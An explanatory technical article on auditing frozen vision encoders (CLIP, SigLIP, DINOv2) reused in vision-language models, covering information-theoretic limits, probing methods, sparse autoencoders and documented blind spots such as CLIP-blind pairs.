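# Auditing a frozen foundation component before reusing it inside larger AI systems

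## How one frozen encoder comes to serve many systems

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into vectors of numbers that other parts of a system use. Training a good one takes so much data and computing that most developers never try. Instead, they take an encoder that a large laboratory has trained and released, attach new parts to it, and train those. Often they leave the encoder's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. The encoder is then a frozen component, and any model, application or agent that uses its output is a downstream system.

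The same image encoder can be part of a chatbot, a radiology model and a robot controller, and whatever it represents badly may affect all of them. Someone could examine the encoder once, in a representation audit, instead of testing every finished system for the same weakness. The audit looks only at which differences between images show up in the encoder's outputs.

### What comes out of an encoder

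An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers, often about a thousand) that represents an input or part of one. Training gives similar inputs embeddings that are close together. Two photographs of dogs should get vectors that point in nearly the same direction, while a photograph of a bridge should get one that points in a different direction. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

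Xiao (2025), in *Vision Encoders in Vision-Language Models*, surveyed more than 70 vision-language models (VLMs), systems that answer in text about images, and found that nearly all of them use the same encoder design, the Vision Transformer. This encoder divides the image into a grid of small squares called patches. It multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to produce one vector per patch, then adds numbers that encode the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class token ([CLS]), which doesn't correspond to any patch, at the front of the sequence. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each of which uses self-attention to update every vector with a weighted mix of information from the others.

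The encoder outputs one patch token for each square, which describes that square in the context of the rest of the picture, and the [CLS] token, which summarizes the whole picture. CLIP, the encoder that most early VLMs used, multiplies its [CLS] token by one more matrix to produce its pooled embedding, a single vector for the entire image.

### How CLIP and DINOv2 learn

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them, and trained an image encoder and a text encoder side by side. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, with N set at 32,768. For every image the encoders have to pick out its own caption from all those in the batch, and for every caption its own image. Writing s<sub>ij</sub> for the cosine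 similarity of image i and caption j, multiplied by a learned scale, the quantity that training minimises is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for image i, and the second is the probability of choosing the right image for caption i. Training pulls the true pairs together and pushes apart the roughly one billion wrong pairings in the batch.

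Radford and colleagues first tried to make the network predict the caption word by word, but dropped this approach because the network learned too slowly. Matching whole captions is easier, but it rewards CLIP for capturing a visual detail only if that detail helps tell one caption from the others. Google's SigLIP keeps the image-and-caption set-up but treats each pairing as a separate yes-or-no question, so the pairings in a batch no longer compete. SigLIP 2 adds tasks, including writing captions and locating the objects that a phrase describes.

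Meta's DINOv2 is trained without captions. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argued that captions only approximate what an image contains, so training on them limits what an encoder retains. They trained instead on 142 million images, chosen from 1.2 billion on the web for their resemblance to images in curated collections. The method uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. They receive different crops of the same picture, and each turns its [CLS] token into a set of scores. The student learns to match the teacher's scores. It also receives pictures with some patches hidden, and learns to match the teacher's output for those patches when the teacher receives the same pictures with nothing hidden. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. Oquab and colleagues wanted features that work "without finetuning", so that people could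 use the encoder frozen.

### One picture through LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5 is an open VLM from 2023 and among the simplest. It consists of a CLIP encoder, a language model, and a small trained network between them called the connector. Suppose a user submits a photograph of a mug beside a plate and asks which is on the left.

Software first pads the photograph to a square and scales it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, where "L" means large and 14 is the width of a patch in pixels. Since 336 divided by 14 is 24, the image forms a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, and the encoder produces one token for each. LLaVA-1.5 takes these patch tokens from the encoder's second-to-last layer, where each is a list of 1,024 numbers. The language model, Vicuna-7B in the smaller version, represents each word or piece of a word as a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the connector uses two layers to convert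 each patch token to that length. *OnceSelect* (2026), which reuses the same parts, documents this conversion. The 576 converted vectors then join the question's vectors in one sequence, from which the language model produces its answer.

In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) point out that CLIP matches images to captions using only its pooled embedding (the projected [CLS] token), while LLaVA-1.5 leaves out that embedding and passes all 576 patch tokens to the language model.

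LLaVA-1.5 keeps the two training stages of the original LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). The encoder stays frozen in both. The first stage trains only the connector, until the language model can produce an image's caption from the converted vectors. The second stage trains the connector and the language model together on questions and answers about images.

In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-1.5 on 558,000 examples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second. The stages took about 6 and 20 hours on eight A100 processors, or some 200 processor-hours in total. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP's largest Vision Transformer for 12 days on 256 V100 processors, or about 74,000 processor-hours. The A100 is newer and faster, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still very large.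 A university group could afford to train LLaVA-1.5 because it reused CLIP's already trained encoder.

### Why builders leave the encoder alone

Freezing also reduces the memory and computation needed for the new training run. To change an encoder's weights, a training program has to keep the encoder's intermediate results in memory. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which describes a small cybersecurity model, reports that freezing the encoder halved this memory. A frozen encoder also gives the same output for the same image every time, so builders can run it once over the whole training set and store the vectors. Google did this for its open Gemma 3 models, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that it added no computation to language-model training.

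Freezing an encoder also keeps its output stable. A connector and a language model adapt to the particular vectors that one encoder produces, so they no longer fit the encoder if those vectors change. Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes an example. To build MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, the team fine-tuned Gemma 3's encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, then had to readapt the language model to it for both everyday and medical images. Search systems have a similar problem because they keep large databases of stored embeddings. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) notes that freezing an existing text-embedding model spares its users from recomputing their stored embeddings.

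Researchers also use frozen encoders because they make systems easier to compare. If two systems contain the same frozen encoder, any difference between them must come from somewhere else. Li and colleagues relied on this when they compared CLIP with VLMs built on it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) varied the encoder instead. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, they used one recipe to join 70 frozen encoders to three small language models, so that they could attribute differences among the 210 resulting systems to the encoder and its fit with the language model.

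It is less clear how much freezing an encoder reduces accuracy. In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model averaged between 68.2% and 68.6% in the staged version of its late training, whether the encoder was frozen, trainable or a mixture of the two. But the developers of EmbeddingGemma 2 saw large gains from retraining their encoder.

### Which systems share an encoder

LLaVA-1.5-7B, Phi-3-V-3.8B and LLaMA-3-V-8B each have a different language model but share the same frozen image encoder, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. Li and colleagues describe all three as passing patch tokens through a two-layer connector to the language model. *RELAY* (November 2026) still uses a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14, the 224-pixel version, and specifies the file's exact revision.

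Newer VLMs more often start from SigLIP. Xiao's table lists 17 under the SigLIP family and 12 under OpenAI's CLIP. Two systems in the same family may still have different weights, because some builders train the encoder further.

One SigLIP encoder of 417 million parameters serves the 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. Google fine-tuned it on visual-assistant data, then kept it frozen while training the language models. T5Gemma 2 uses the same encoder design, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how both families average the encoder's 4,096 patch vectors down to 256 before passing them to the language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a frozen vision encoder of 150 million parameters for the two smallest models and a frozen one of 550 million for the two largest.

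Google released the retrained encoder from MedGemma separately, as MedSigLIP. For MedGemma 1.5, the developers froze this encoder and trained only the language model, according to Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). The encoder accepts only flat colour images, so they fed it each three-dimensional CT or MRI scan as a series of up to 85 slices. Other groups have reused the encoder too. In *VITAL* (2026), a frozen MedSigLIP supplies target vectors for training a different medical model that has its own encoder. Two other systems fall between freezing an encoder and fully retraining it. *Google-MedGemma Based Abnormality Detection in Musculoskeletal radiographs* (2025) describes an X-ray classifier whose builders froze the lower layers of MedGemma's encoder and retrained the last two to four blocks. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning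 for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model whose builders started from SigLIP 2 and trained small matrices added inside it, which left the original weights unchanged but changed the encoder's outputs.

Outside medicine, the cybersecurity model VectraYX-Vision-1B keeps SigLIP frozen by default, as does the model in *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling* (2026), which answers questions about the layout of scenes. *LLaRA* (2024) turned a pretrained LLaVA into a robot policy by updating only its language model and connector, leaving the encoder unchanged. DINOv2 is rarer in VLMs. In Xiao's table it appears only alongside encoders trained on text, with CLIP and SigLIP in Cambrian-1 (2024) and with SigLIP in Cobra (2024).

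Some prominent systems do not fit the pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP 2, but its developers trained the encoder further. They froze it only during the first, short stage of joining it to the language model, then trained all the parts together (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). InternVL3's encoder also changed during joint training, unlike Gemma 3's (*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, 2026). A few new models have no encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) names Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open models of this kind to handle text, sound and images together. In Gemma 4 12B, a single matrix of 35 million parameters converts patches of raw pixels directly into the language model's input.

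### The argument for auditing once

Suppose a hospital group, a robotics firm and a chatbot company all plan to build on the same frozen encoder. Each could build its system and test it directly, but as Yang and colleagues observe, this takes a separate round of training and evaluation for every pairing of encoder and language model. A representation audit needs only the encoder. The argument for relying on such an audit has five premises.

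1. An examiner can find the encoder's defects by studying the encoder alone. One way is to feed it pairs of pictures that differ in a single respect, such as a mug to the left or the right of a plate, and check whether that difference shows up in the vectors.
2. Later parts cannot supply what the encoder does not carry. If two pictures produce identical vectors, the connector and the language model receive identical input from both, and nothing in that input can lead them to different answers.
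3. Later parts will use what the encoder does carry. If left and right are there in the patch tokens, the finished system will answer questions about left and right correctly.
4. Audit results therefore forecast system failures. A list of the distinctions that the encoder loses is also a list of the questions that systems built on it will get wrong.
5. The component and conditions in the audit are those of the later use. The weights are the same, and so are the image size, the layer that supplies the vectors and the kind of picture.

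Hence one audit can stand in for many system tests.

If later parts cannot supply what the encoder lacks, a bad audit result counts against every downstream system, including those not yet built. A good result counts in favour of them all only if later parts also use whatever the encoder provides, so a builder needs this second premise before skipping a test. Because the audit matches how the encoder is used, the hospital, the robotics firm and the chatbot company can rely on an examination that none of them carried out.

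## What it means for a concept to be missing, hard to read or distorted

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an encoder records which way a dog in a photograph is facing. If the encoder produces identical vectors for the photograph and its mirror image, that information is missing. Most defects are less clear-cut. The vectors may differ in a way that the next part of the system cannot use, or they may differ in the right way for most pictures and in the wrong way for a few. A better connector can fix only some of these defects, so anyone acting on an audit needs to know which kind the auditor found.

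Let X be an image, Y a property that varies between images (here, whether the dog faces left or right), and Z = f(X) the encoder's output. A reader is anything that takes Z and produces an answer, such as a small test model or a connector combined with a language model.

- A *missing concept* is a distinction about which Z carries no information. Someone who knew Z exactly and had unlimited computing power would still be guessing.
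- A *hard-to-read concept* is a distinction that Z does carry, but that the reader in question cannot extract. Another reader might manage it.
- A *distorted concept* is a distinction that Z carries in a form tied to something else, such as the background, so that it misleads in certain cases.

Whether a concept is missing, hard to read or distorted depends on which output counts as Z. A concept that is absent from CLIP's pooled embedding may still reach LLaVA-1.5's language model through the patch tokens. The answer also depends on the collection of images. If leashes in the collection usually trail behind the dog, an encoder that records only leashes carries some information about the dog's direction.

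### The limit that applies to every reader

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty, or entropy, of 1 bit, and so does the direction of a dog that is equally likely to face either way. The mutual information between Z and Y is the amount by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about Y:

$$I(Z;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z)$$

Here H(Y) is the entropy of Y, and H(Y | Z) is the average entropy of Y that remains after observing Z. A concept is missing when I(Z;Y) = 0.

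The data processing inequality is a theorem about what happens when a reader computes something from Z. If g is any such computation, then

$$I(g(Z);Y)\le I(Z;Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

Anyone who has Z can compute g(Z), so g(Z) contains no information about Y that is not already in Z. A language model's weights may hold a lot of information about dogs, but training fixed them before this picture arrived, so they hold nothing about this particular dog. This inequality is the second premise of the argument for auditing once, that later parts cannot supply what the encoder does not carry.

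The inequality limits how much information any reader can extract, and many readers extract far less. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. By the standard measure, these carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but an analyst without the key can't use them.

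Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family of readers, written V, which might contain all linear models or all networks of a certain size. Each reader f in the family receives Z and assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. Its log loss is the average of −log f[Z](Y), which is low when it gives high probability to the right answer. The usable information is the amount by which Z lowers the best log loss that the family can achieve:

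$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\right]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log f[Z](Y)\right]$$

The symbol ∅ means that the reader receives no input and has to rely on how common each answer is. If V contains every possible reader, the formula equals ordinary mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that if V contains only linear readers, a representation that stores the concept in a strongly nonlinear form can have high mutual information but low usable information.

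Processing can increase usable information, so usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. For example, decrypting a message makes more of its information usable without adding mutual information. A connector can likewise increase the information available to a language model by converting the encoder's vectors into a form the model can use. But it cannot add mutual information, so it cannot recover a concept that is missing from those vectors.

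An auditor can also measure the usable information that a particular kind of reader gets from an encoder much more easily than the total information present. The total is the mutual information, which is notoriously difficult to estimate when Z has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For usable information, Xu and colleagues prove an error bound on estimates made from a sample. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as long as the family of readers is not too flexible.

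### Four encoders for one dog

Four imaginary encoders illustrate how the cases differ. Each one processes photographs of dogs. Half the dogs face left and half face right, and one photograph in ten has an unusual background.

| Encoder | Information about direction | Best accuracy of any reader | Accuracy of a trained linear reader | Best reader's accuracy on unusual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
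| (a) Output does not depend on direction | 0 bits | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| (b) Direction is the XOR of two stored bits | 1 bit | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| (c) Stored direction is wrong at random in 10% of pictures | 0.53 bits | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| (d) Stored direction is wrong on unusual backgrounds only | 0.53 bits | 90% | 90% | 0% |

The concept is missing from encoder (a), so every reader gets half the pictures right, however much it is trained. The score is 50% only because half the dogs face left. If 70% did, a reader that always answered "left" would score 70% without any information about which way each dog faces.

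Encoder (b) stores two bits, A and B. A is an incidental property of the picture, such as whether the sky is light or dark. B equals A when the dog faces left and differs from it when the dog faces right, so the direction is given by XOR ("exclusive or"), the operation that checks whether two bits differ. Together the bits settle the direction, so Z carries the full 1 bit, but neither bit is any use alone. A linear reader multiplies each bit by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. If the bits are coded as +1 and −1, the scores it gives to the correct answer in the four possible cases add up to zero, whatever the weights. Raising the score in one case therefore lowers it elsewhere, and a drop in score increases the log loss more than an equal rise reduces it. Training ends with all the weights at zero and a probability of 50% for every picture,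 so the usable information for linear readers is exactly 0 bits. Hand-picked weights can get three of the four cases right, for an accuracy of 75%, but their log loss is worse than that of pure guessing. Direction is therefore hard to read for a linear reader, although a network with one hidden layer can easily compute XOR and get every picture right.

Encoder (c) stores direction in a single bit, which is wrong in 10% of pictures. Because a frozen encoder's output is repeatable, these errors are not literally random. They might depend on fine details of the pixels that leave no other trace in Z, and for a reader that amounts to the same thing. The information is

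$$1-\left(-0.1\log_2 0.1-0.9\log_2 0.9\right)\approx 0.53\text{ bits}$$

An error rate of 10% destroys nearly half of the information. Any reader does best to trust the bit and accept being wrong one time in ten. Part of the concept is missing, and the errors are spread evenly across all kinds of pictures.

In encoder (d) the concept is distorted. The bit is right on every ordinary background and wrong on every unusual one, and nothing else in Z records which kind of background the picture has. Averaged over the collection, this encoder is indistinguishable from (c), with the same 0.53 bits and 90% accuracy. But a reader that relies on the bit gets every unusual picture wrong, which is worse than guessing, so a robot using it in an unusual place would fail every time.

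The loss in (d) also differs in kind, because within the unusual group the bit still determines the direction perfectly, only in reverse. A reader given the background from another source could therefore undo the error. If the encoder recorded the background in a second bit, Z would carry the full 1 bit of information, and a network that combined the two bits would get every picture right. A linear reader trained on the whole collection would still score 90% and get every picture in the unusual group wrong, since the background alone does not favour left or right.

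### Where the second premise stops applying

The data processing inequality applies to a reader whose only information about the picture is Z, as in a single pass through one encoder, but many systems have other sources of information about the picture.

If a system has two encoders, its reader can use at most the information in their outputs, Z<sub>1</sub> and Z<sub>2</sub>, together. Cambrian-1, which combines DINOv2 with CLIP and SigLIP, can in principle answer a question that can't be answered from CLIP's output alone. An agent can also crop a photograph, enlarge the crop and run it through the same encoder again. The new output is computed from the original pixels rather than from Z, so it may contain details that the first pass lost.

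The wording of a question can reveal part of the answer too. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) uses pairs of questions about the colours of two objects in the same photograph, such as an upper animal and a lower one. A classifier given only the question text got both answers right for 2.3% of the pairs, compared with 1% for random guessing. This effect is small, but a question about a dog's direction that mentions a sledge or a thrown ball could easily reveal more.

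All of this is consistent with the theorem. When an auditor finds that a concept is missing from the output, the finding applies to every system that gets its information about the picture only from that output. The auditor has to check separately whether a given system has any other source.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a small model trained on frozen representations to test whether it can read a concept from them. To probe for direction, an auditor collects photographs of dogs whose direction is known and makes them as alike as possible in other respects, for instance by adding the mirror image of each one. The auditor runs all the pictures through the frozen encoder, stores the vectors and sets some pictures aside, keeping each photograph together with its mirror image. A linear probe then computes the probability that the dog in a picture faces left as

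$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

where z is the stored vector. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b to minimise the log loss. Finally, the auditor scores the probe on the pictures set aside and compares the result with the score for always giving the commonest answer. The drop in log loss relative to that constant answer estimates the usable information for linear readers.

A failed probe does not prove that the concept is missing, because another kind of probe might succeed. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, found a real counterpart of the XOR encoder. They tested whether probes could predict from two patch tokens whether the patches belong to the same object. A linear probe adds a weighted sum of one token to a weighted sum of the other, so it cannot express whether the two match. A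 quadratic probe multiplies features of one token by features of the other. On DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe reached 90.2% accuracy, against 72.6% for always answering "different", and the linear probe did markedly worse than the quadratic one. Self-attention also compares tokens by multiplying them, so a language model might well extract what a linear probe cannot.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues got an even sharper contrast by changing how the probe combines the patch tokens. They froze one SigLIP encoder and drew scenes that placed a small target object, such as a red circle, among 10 to 50 others. Some of the others had the target's colour and some had its shape, so only the combination identified it. The probe had to pick the target's combination from six possibilities. It got credit only if it was right on both the original scene and an edited version in which the target had swapped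 its colour or shape with another object, so guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time.

In crowded scenes, a probe on the average of all 729 patch tokens scored 3.5%, and one on SigLIP's own summary vector scored 3.2%. Both were almost perfect when the target appeared alone. The researchers then trained a probe that scores every patch token and takes an average weighted towards the high-scoring ones. It had to learn which tokens to weight without being given the target's location, and it scored 93.5%. A probe that averaged only the patches the researchers had marked as covering the target scored 99.3%. SigLIP's patch tokens therefore carry almost all the information about which colour goes with which shape, but anyone who tested only the pooled vectors would have concluded that the model loses it. CLIP and SigLIP 2 showed the same trends.

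Averaging hides the target by diluting it. If an edit changes M of the N patch tokens, the average moves by only M/N of the typical change in those tokens. For four patches out of 729, that is about 0.5%. The average also shifts when irrelevant objects in the scene change. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that these changes moved the pooled vectors 7 to 15 times more than changes to the target did.

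A low score can also come from bad test data. When the same researchers used the paired colour questions about real photographs, the weighted-average probe got 17% of the pairs right, about four times the score of the pooled probes. Even the probe given the target's location got only 33%. They attribute much of the shortfall to inaccurate bounding boxes and colour labels, and to multicoloured objects, more than to the encoder.

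A successful probe must be interpreted just as carefully, because it may have learned the task itself. With enough training data, a flexible probe can learn almost any labelling of the inputs, provided that the vectors still distinguish one input from another. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, an early text encoder. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

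A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network's result is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have memorised nearly everything. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on real tags. In the dog example, an auditor could toss a coin to label each breed "left" or "right", then test how well the same probe learns those labels.

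Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a way to separate what a representation encodes from what a probe can learn, but selectivity has problems. *Probing via Prompting* tested a different kind of probe, which prompts a language model for the answer. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task.

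That made it the worst probe by selectivity of those compared in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels depends only on the probe. It also depends on how easily the probe can identify a word from its vector, which is a property of the representation. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a high score, but not evidence that the concept is missing.

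A probe can also succeed by reading something that is only correlated with the concept. In the crowded scenes, the accuracy of the probe on averaged tokens rose by 28.4 points when the number of decoys with the target's shape went from one to three, and fell by 24.9 points when the extra decoys had the other possible target shape. As Michalkiewicz and colleagues suggest, the probe was apparently counting shapes across the whole scene. The concept it read was distorted, because its answers were right only when the count happened to agree with the target. Edited pairs exposed this because the edits did not change the overall counts of colours and shapes.

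Scores for separate groups of pictures can reveal distortion too. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) revisited whether two patches belong to the same object and broke the result down by distance. The farther apart two patches of one object are, the less likely the probe is to link them, until the rate levels off above zero. The signal is also weaker on large objects and more likely to merge two separate objects when they are of the same class. An overall accuracy of 90% doesn't show these patterns, just as the 90% for encoder (d) doesn't show its failure on unusual backgrounds.

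A probe can correctly read a concept from a representation even if nothing else in the system uses it. Testing whether the concept is used requires altering the representation and measuring the effect. Li, Salehi and colleagues shuffled the part of DINOv2's tokens that signals which patches belong together, and both its performance at outlining objects and its score on its own training task got worse. That is good evidence that DINOv2 and the simple classifiers they attached to it use the signal, but a language model that receives the same tokens may not. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a probe's result proves neither the presence nor the absence of visual evidence, and derives bounds that allow for the probe's mistakes.

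### Inventories of what an encoder represents

A probe tests only for concepts that an auditor has thought of. To build an inventory, the auditor starts from the encoder instead, splits its activity into units and then tries to find out what each unit responds to.

The units can be the encoder's own neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each vector z as a much longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs z from it:

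$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^{\top}z),\qquad \hat z=W_D^{\top}h,\qquad L=\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss L penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous entries in h, with λ setting the balance between them. Each entry, called a latent, is then meant to stand for one recognisable concept. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on tokens from CLIP's image encoder, and found its latents more useful than the raw tokens for predicting CLIP's mistakes.

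Someone still has to work out what the units mean. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automated this step in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. For each neuron, SemanticLens finds the 30 or so images that activate it most and crops them to the relevant region. It runs the crops through a second model such as CLIP and averages the resulting vectors. An auditor can then type "palm tree" and get the neurons whose average vectors are closest to the second model's vector for that phrase.

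To audit a model with SemanticLens, the auditor lists the concepts it should and should not rely on for a decision, checks which of them the important neurons match, and then tests the model on pictures that contain only the unwanted concepts. Dreyer and colleagues did this for the class "ox" in ResNet50v2, an image classifier. They found influential neurons for horns and rough fur, but also for palm trees, carts and Indian people, who often appear with oxen in the training photographs. They then generated pictures with all three and no ox. In more than half of these, "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers.

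They also examined a classifier for skin cancer and found that it relied on plasters, rulers and reddened skin. Removing 40 neurons whose labels matched these cues, out of 512 in one layer, raised its accuracy on clean pictures of melanoma from 71.4% to 72.8%, but the classifier remained highly sensitive to the cues. Adding a red tint still lowered its accuracy on harmless spots by more than 20 points. Only retraining largely solved the problem. Evidently, neurons without matching labels also carried those cues.

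For a concept that an auditor can already name, a plain probe is usually the better tool. An SAE's latents are a function of z, so by the data processing inequality they cannot contain more information about the concept than z does. At best they make that information easier to use. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested for this benefit on 113 yes-or-no text tasks, using internal vectors from the language model Gemma-2-9B. It measured whether adding probes on SAE latents to five ordinary methods on the raw vectors improved results when the method with the best validation score was chosen for each task. With plentiful, balanced data, the SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. SAE probes also brought no consistent gain with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse than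 ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts.

*AxBench* (2025) reached a similar result on 500 concepts in text: five methods trained on labelled examples detected them significantly better than standard SAEs. Both studies concern language models. There is less evidence on image encoders, and it is somewhat more favourable to SAEs. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trained linear probes to sort pictures into 100 classes, using raw features or SAE latents from DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP, another image-and-text model. Most of the probes scored above 85% on CLIP and above 90% on the other two. SAEs evidently preserve much of the information about what kind of object a picture shows, but recognising objects is an easier test than telling left from right or matching colours to shapes.

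*Position* (2025) accepts the poor results on known concepts but argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown ones. The ox and skin-cancer audits support this use of inventories, although Dreyer and colleagues studied neurons and left SAEs to future work. An auditor would be unlikely to probe an ox classifier for palm trees without some hint that they mattered.

An inventory is much weaker evidence about what an encoder lacks. Dreyer and colleagues found no neuron in ResNet50v2 that matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, and they took this as a gap in the model's knowledge that more training data might fill. That is a reasonable guess, but the information could also be spread over many neurons. In encoder (b), each stored bit is equally common among dogs facing left and dogs facing right, so a list of what each bit responds to would have no entry for direction, even though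 the two bits together determine it. Li, Salehi and colleagues found something similar in DINOv2, where the signal that patches belong to the same object is spread across many dimensions.

The labelling step can also miss concepts. A unit gets its label from the images that activate it most, so a concept that is rare in the auditor's collection may never appear as a label. And if the model that supplies the labels cannot distinguish left from right, no unit will be labelled "dog facing left", however well the audited encoder represents that concept. This is a particular worry when CLIP or a closely related model labels the units of another CLIP model.

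The list of concepts also depends on how the SAE was trained. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that a larger SAE can add concepts that a smaller one missed, but may also replace broad concepts with narrower combinations of them. Two SAEs of the same size can also differ if their training starts from different random numbers. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes a method that gives more consistent concepts from one run to the next, though a consistent list can still be incomplete. It reports that the method keeps about as much information about image classes in a few units as the best SAEs do.

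An auditor can show directly that an encoder loses a distinction by comparing its embeddings for pairs of pictures that differ in that respect. The auditor can also search a large collection for pictures that look clearly different to people but have nearly the same embedding, which doesn't require choosing the distinction in advance.

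## Documented blind spots of vision encoders

The claim that vision-language models (VLMs) inherit blind spots from CLIP comes from a search reported in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (January 2024). Tong and colleagues wanted to explain why VLMs that could discuss a photograph at length still got very simple questions about it wrong. They suspected the encoder, so they looked for visibly different pictures that CLIP gives nearly the same embedding.

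### CLIP-blind pairs

Tong and colleagues searched two large image collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, for what they call CLIP-blind pairs. For a given pair of images, they computed the cosine similarity of the two CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings, then did the same with DINOv2 ViT-L/14. They kept the pair if CLIP's similarity was above 0.95 (an angle of less than about 18 degrees) and DINOv2's was below 0.6 (more than about 53 degrees). DINOv2 stands in for a human observer, who could not look through every possible pair in collections this large.

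The researchers then inspected the image pairs by hand, worked out which visible detail CLIP seemed to have missed, and wrote a simple two-option question about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The resulting Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP) benchmark has 150 pairs and 300 questions, one for each image. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing would give a pair accuracy of 25%.

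Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Even if every mistake had fallen in a different pair, they would have answered both questions correctly in 91% of pairs. Among the models of late 2023, GPT-4V had the highest pair score, at 38.7%, and Gemini also scored above 25%. Bard, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 (24.7%) all scored below 25%, and the original LLaVA scored about 6%.

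A model that cannot distinguish the two pictures in a pair should score worse than guessing. The pictures have opposite correct answers, so a deterministic system that receives identical input from both gives the same answer twice, gets one question right, and fails the pair. Such a system would score 0%, and the original LLaVA scored close to that. LLaVA-1.5 must have received some usable difference between the pictures in many of the pairs.

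Tong and colleagues also tested whether the format of the questions caused GPT-4V's errors. Its score changed from 38.7% to 40.3% when they swapped the two options, and to 37.3% when they relabelled them (1) and (2) instead of (a) and (b). They took this as a sign that the weakness was visual. The test makes a formatting quirk unlikely, but a connector that distorted the encoder's output, or a language model that misinterpreted it, could also cause errors that persist through these changes.

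A CLIP-blind pair is weaker evidence of a missing concept than its name suggests. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, and a model trained on these vectors might use that difference to tell which way the dog is facing. The pair therefore shows that the concept is hard to detect with cosine similarity, but not whether it is missing. The comparison also uses one vector per picture, whereas LLaVA-1.5 reads 576 patch tokens.

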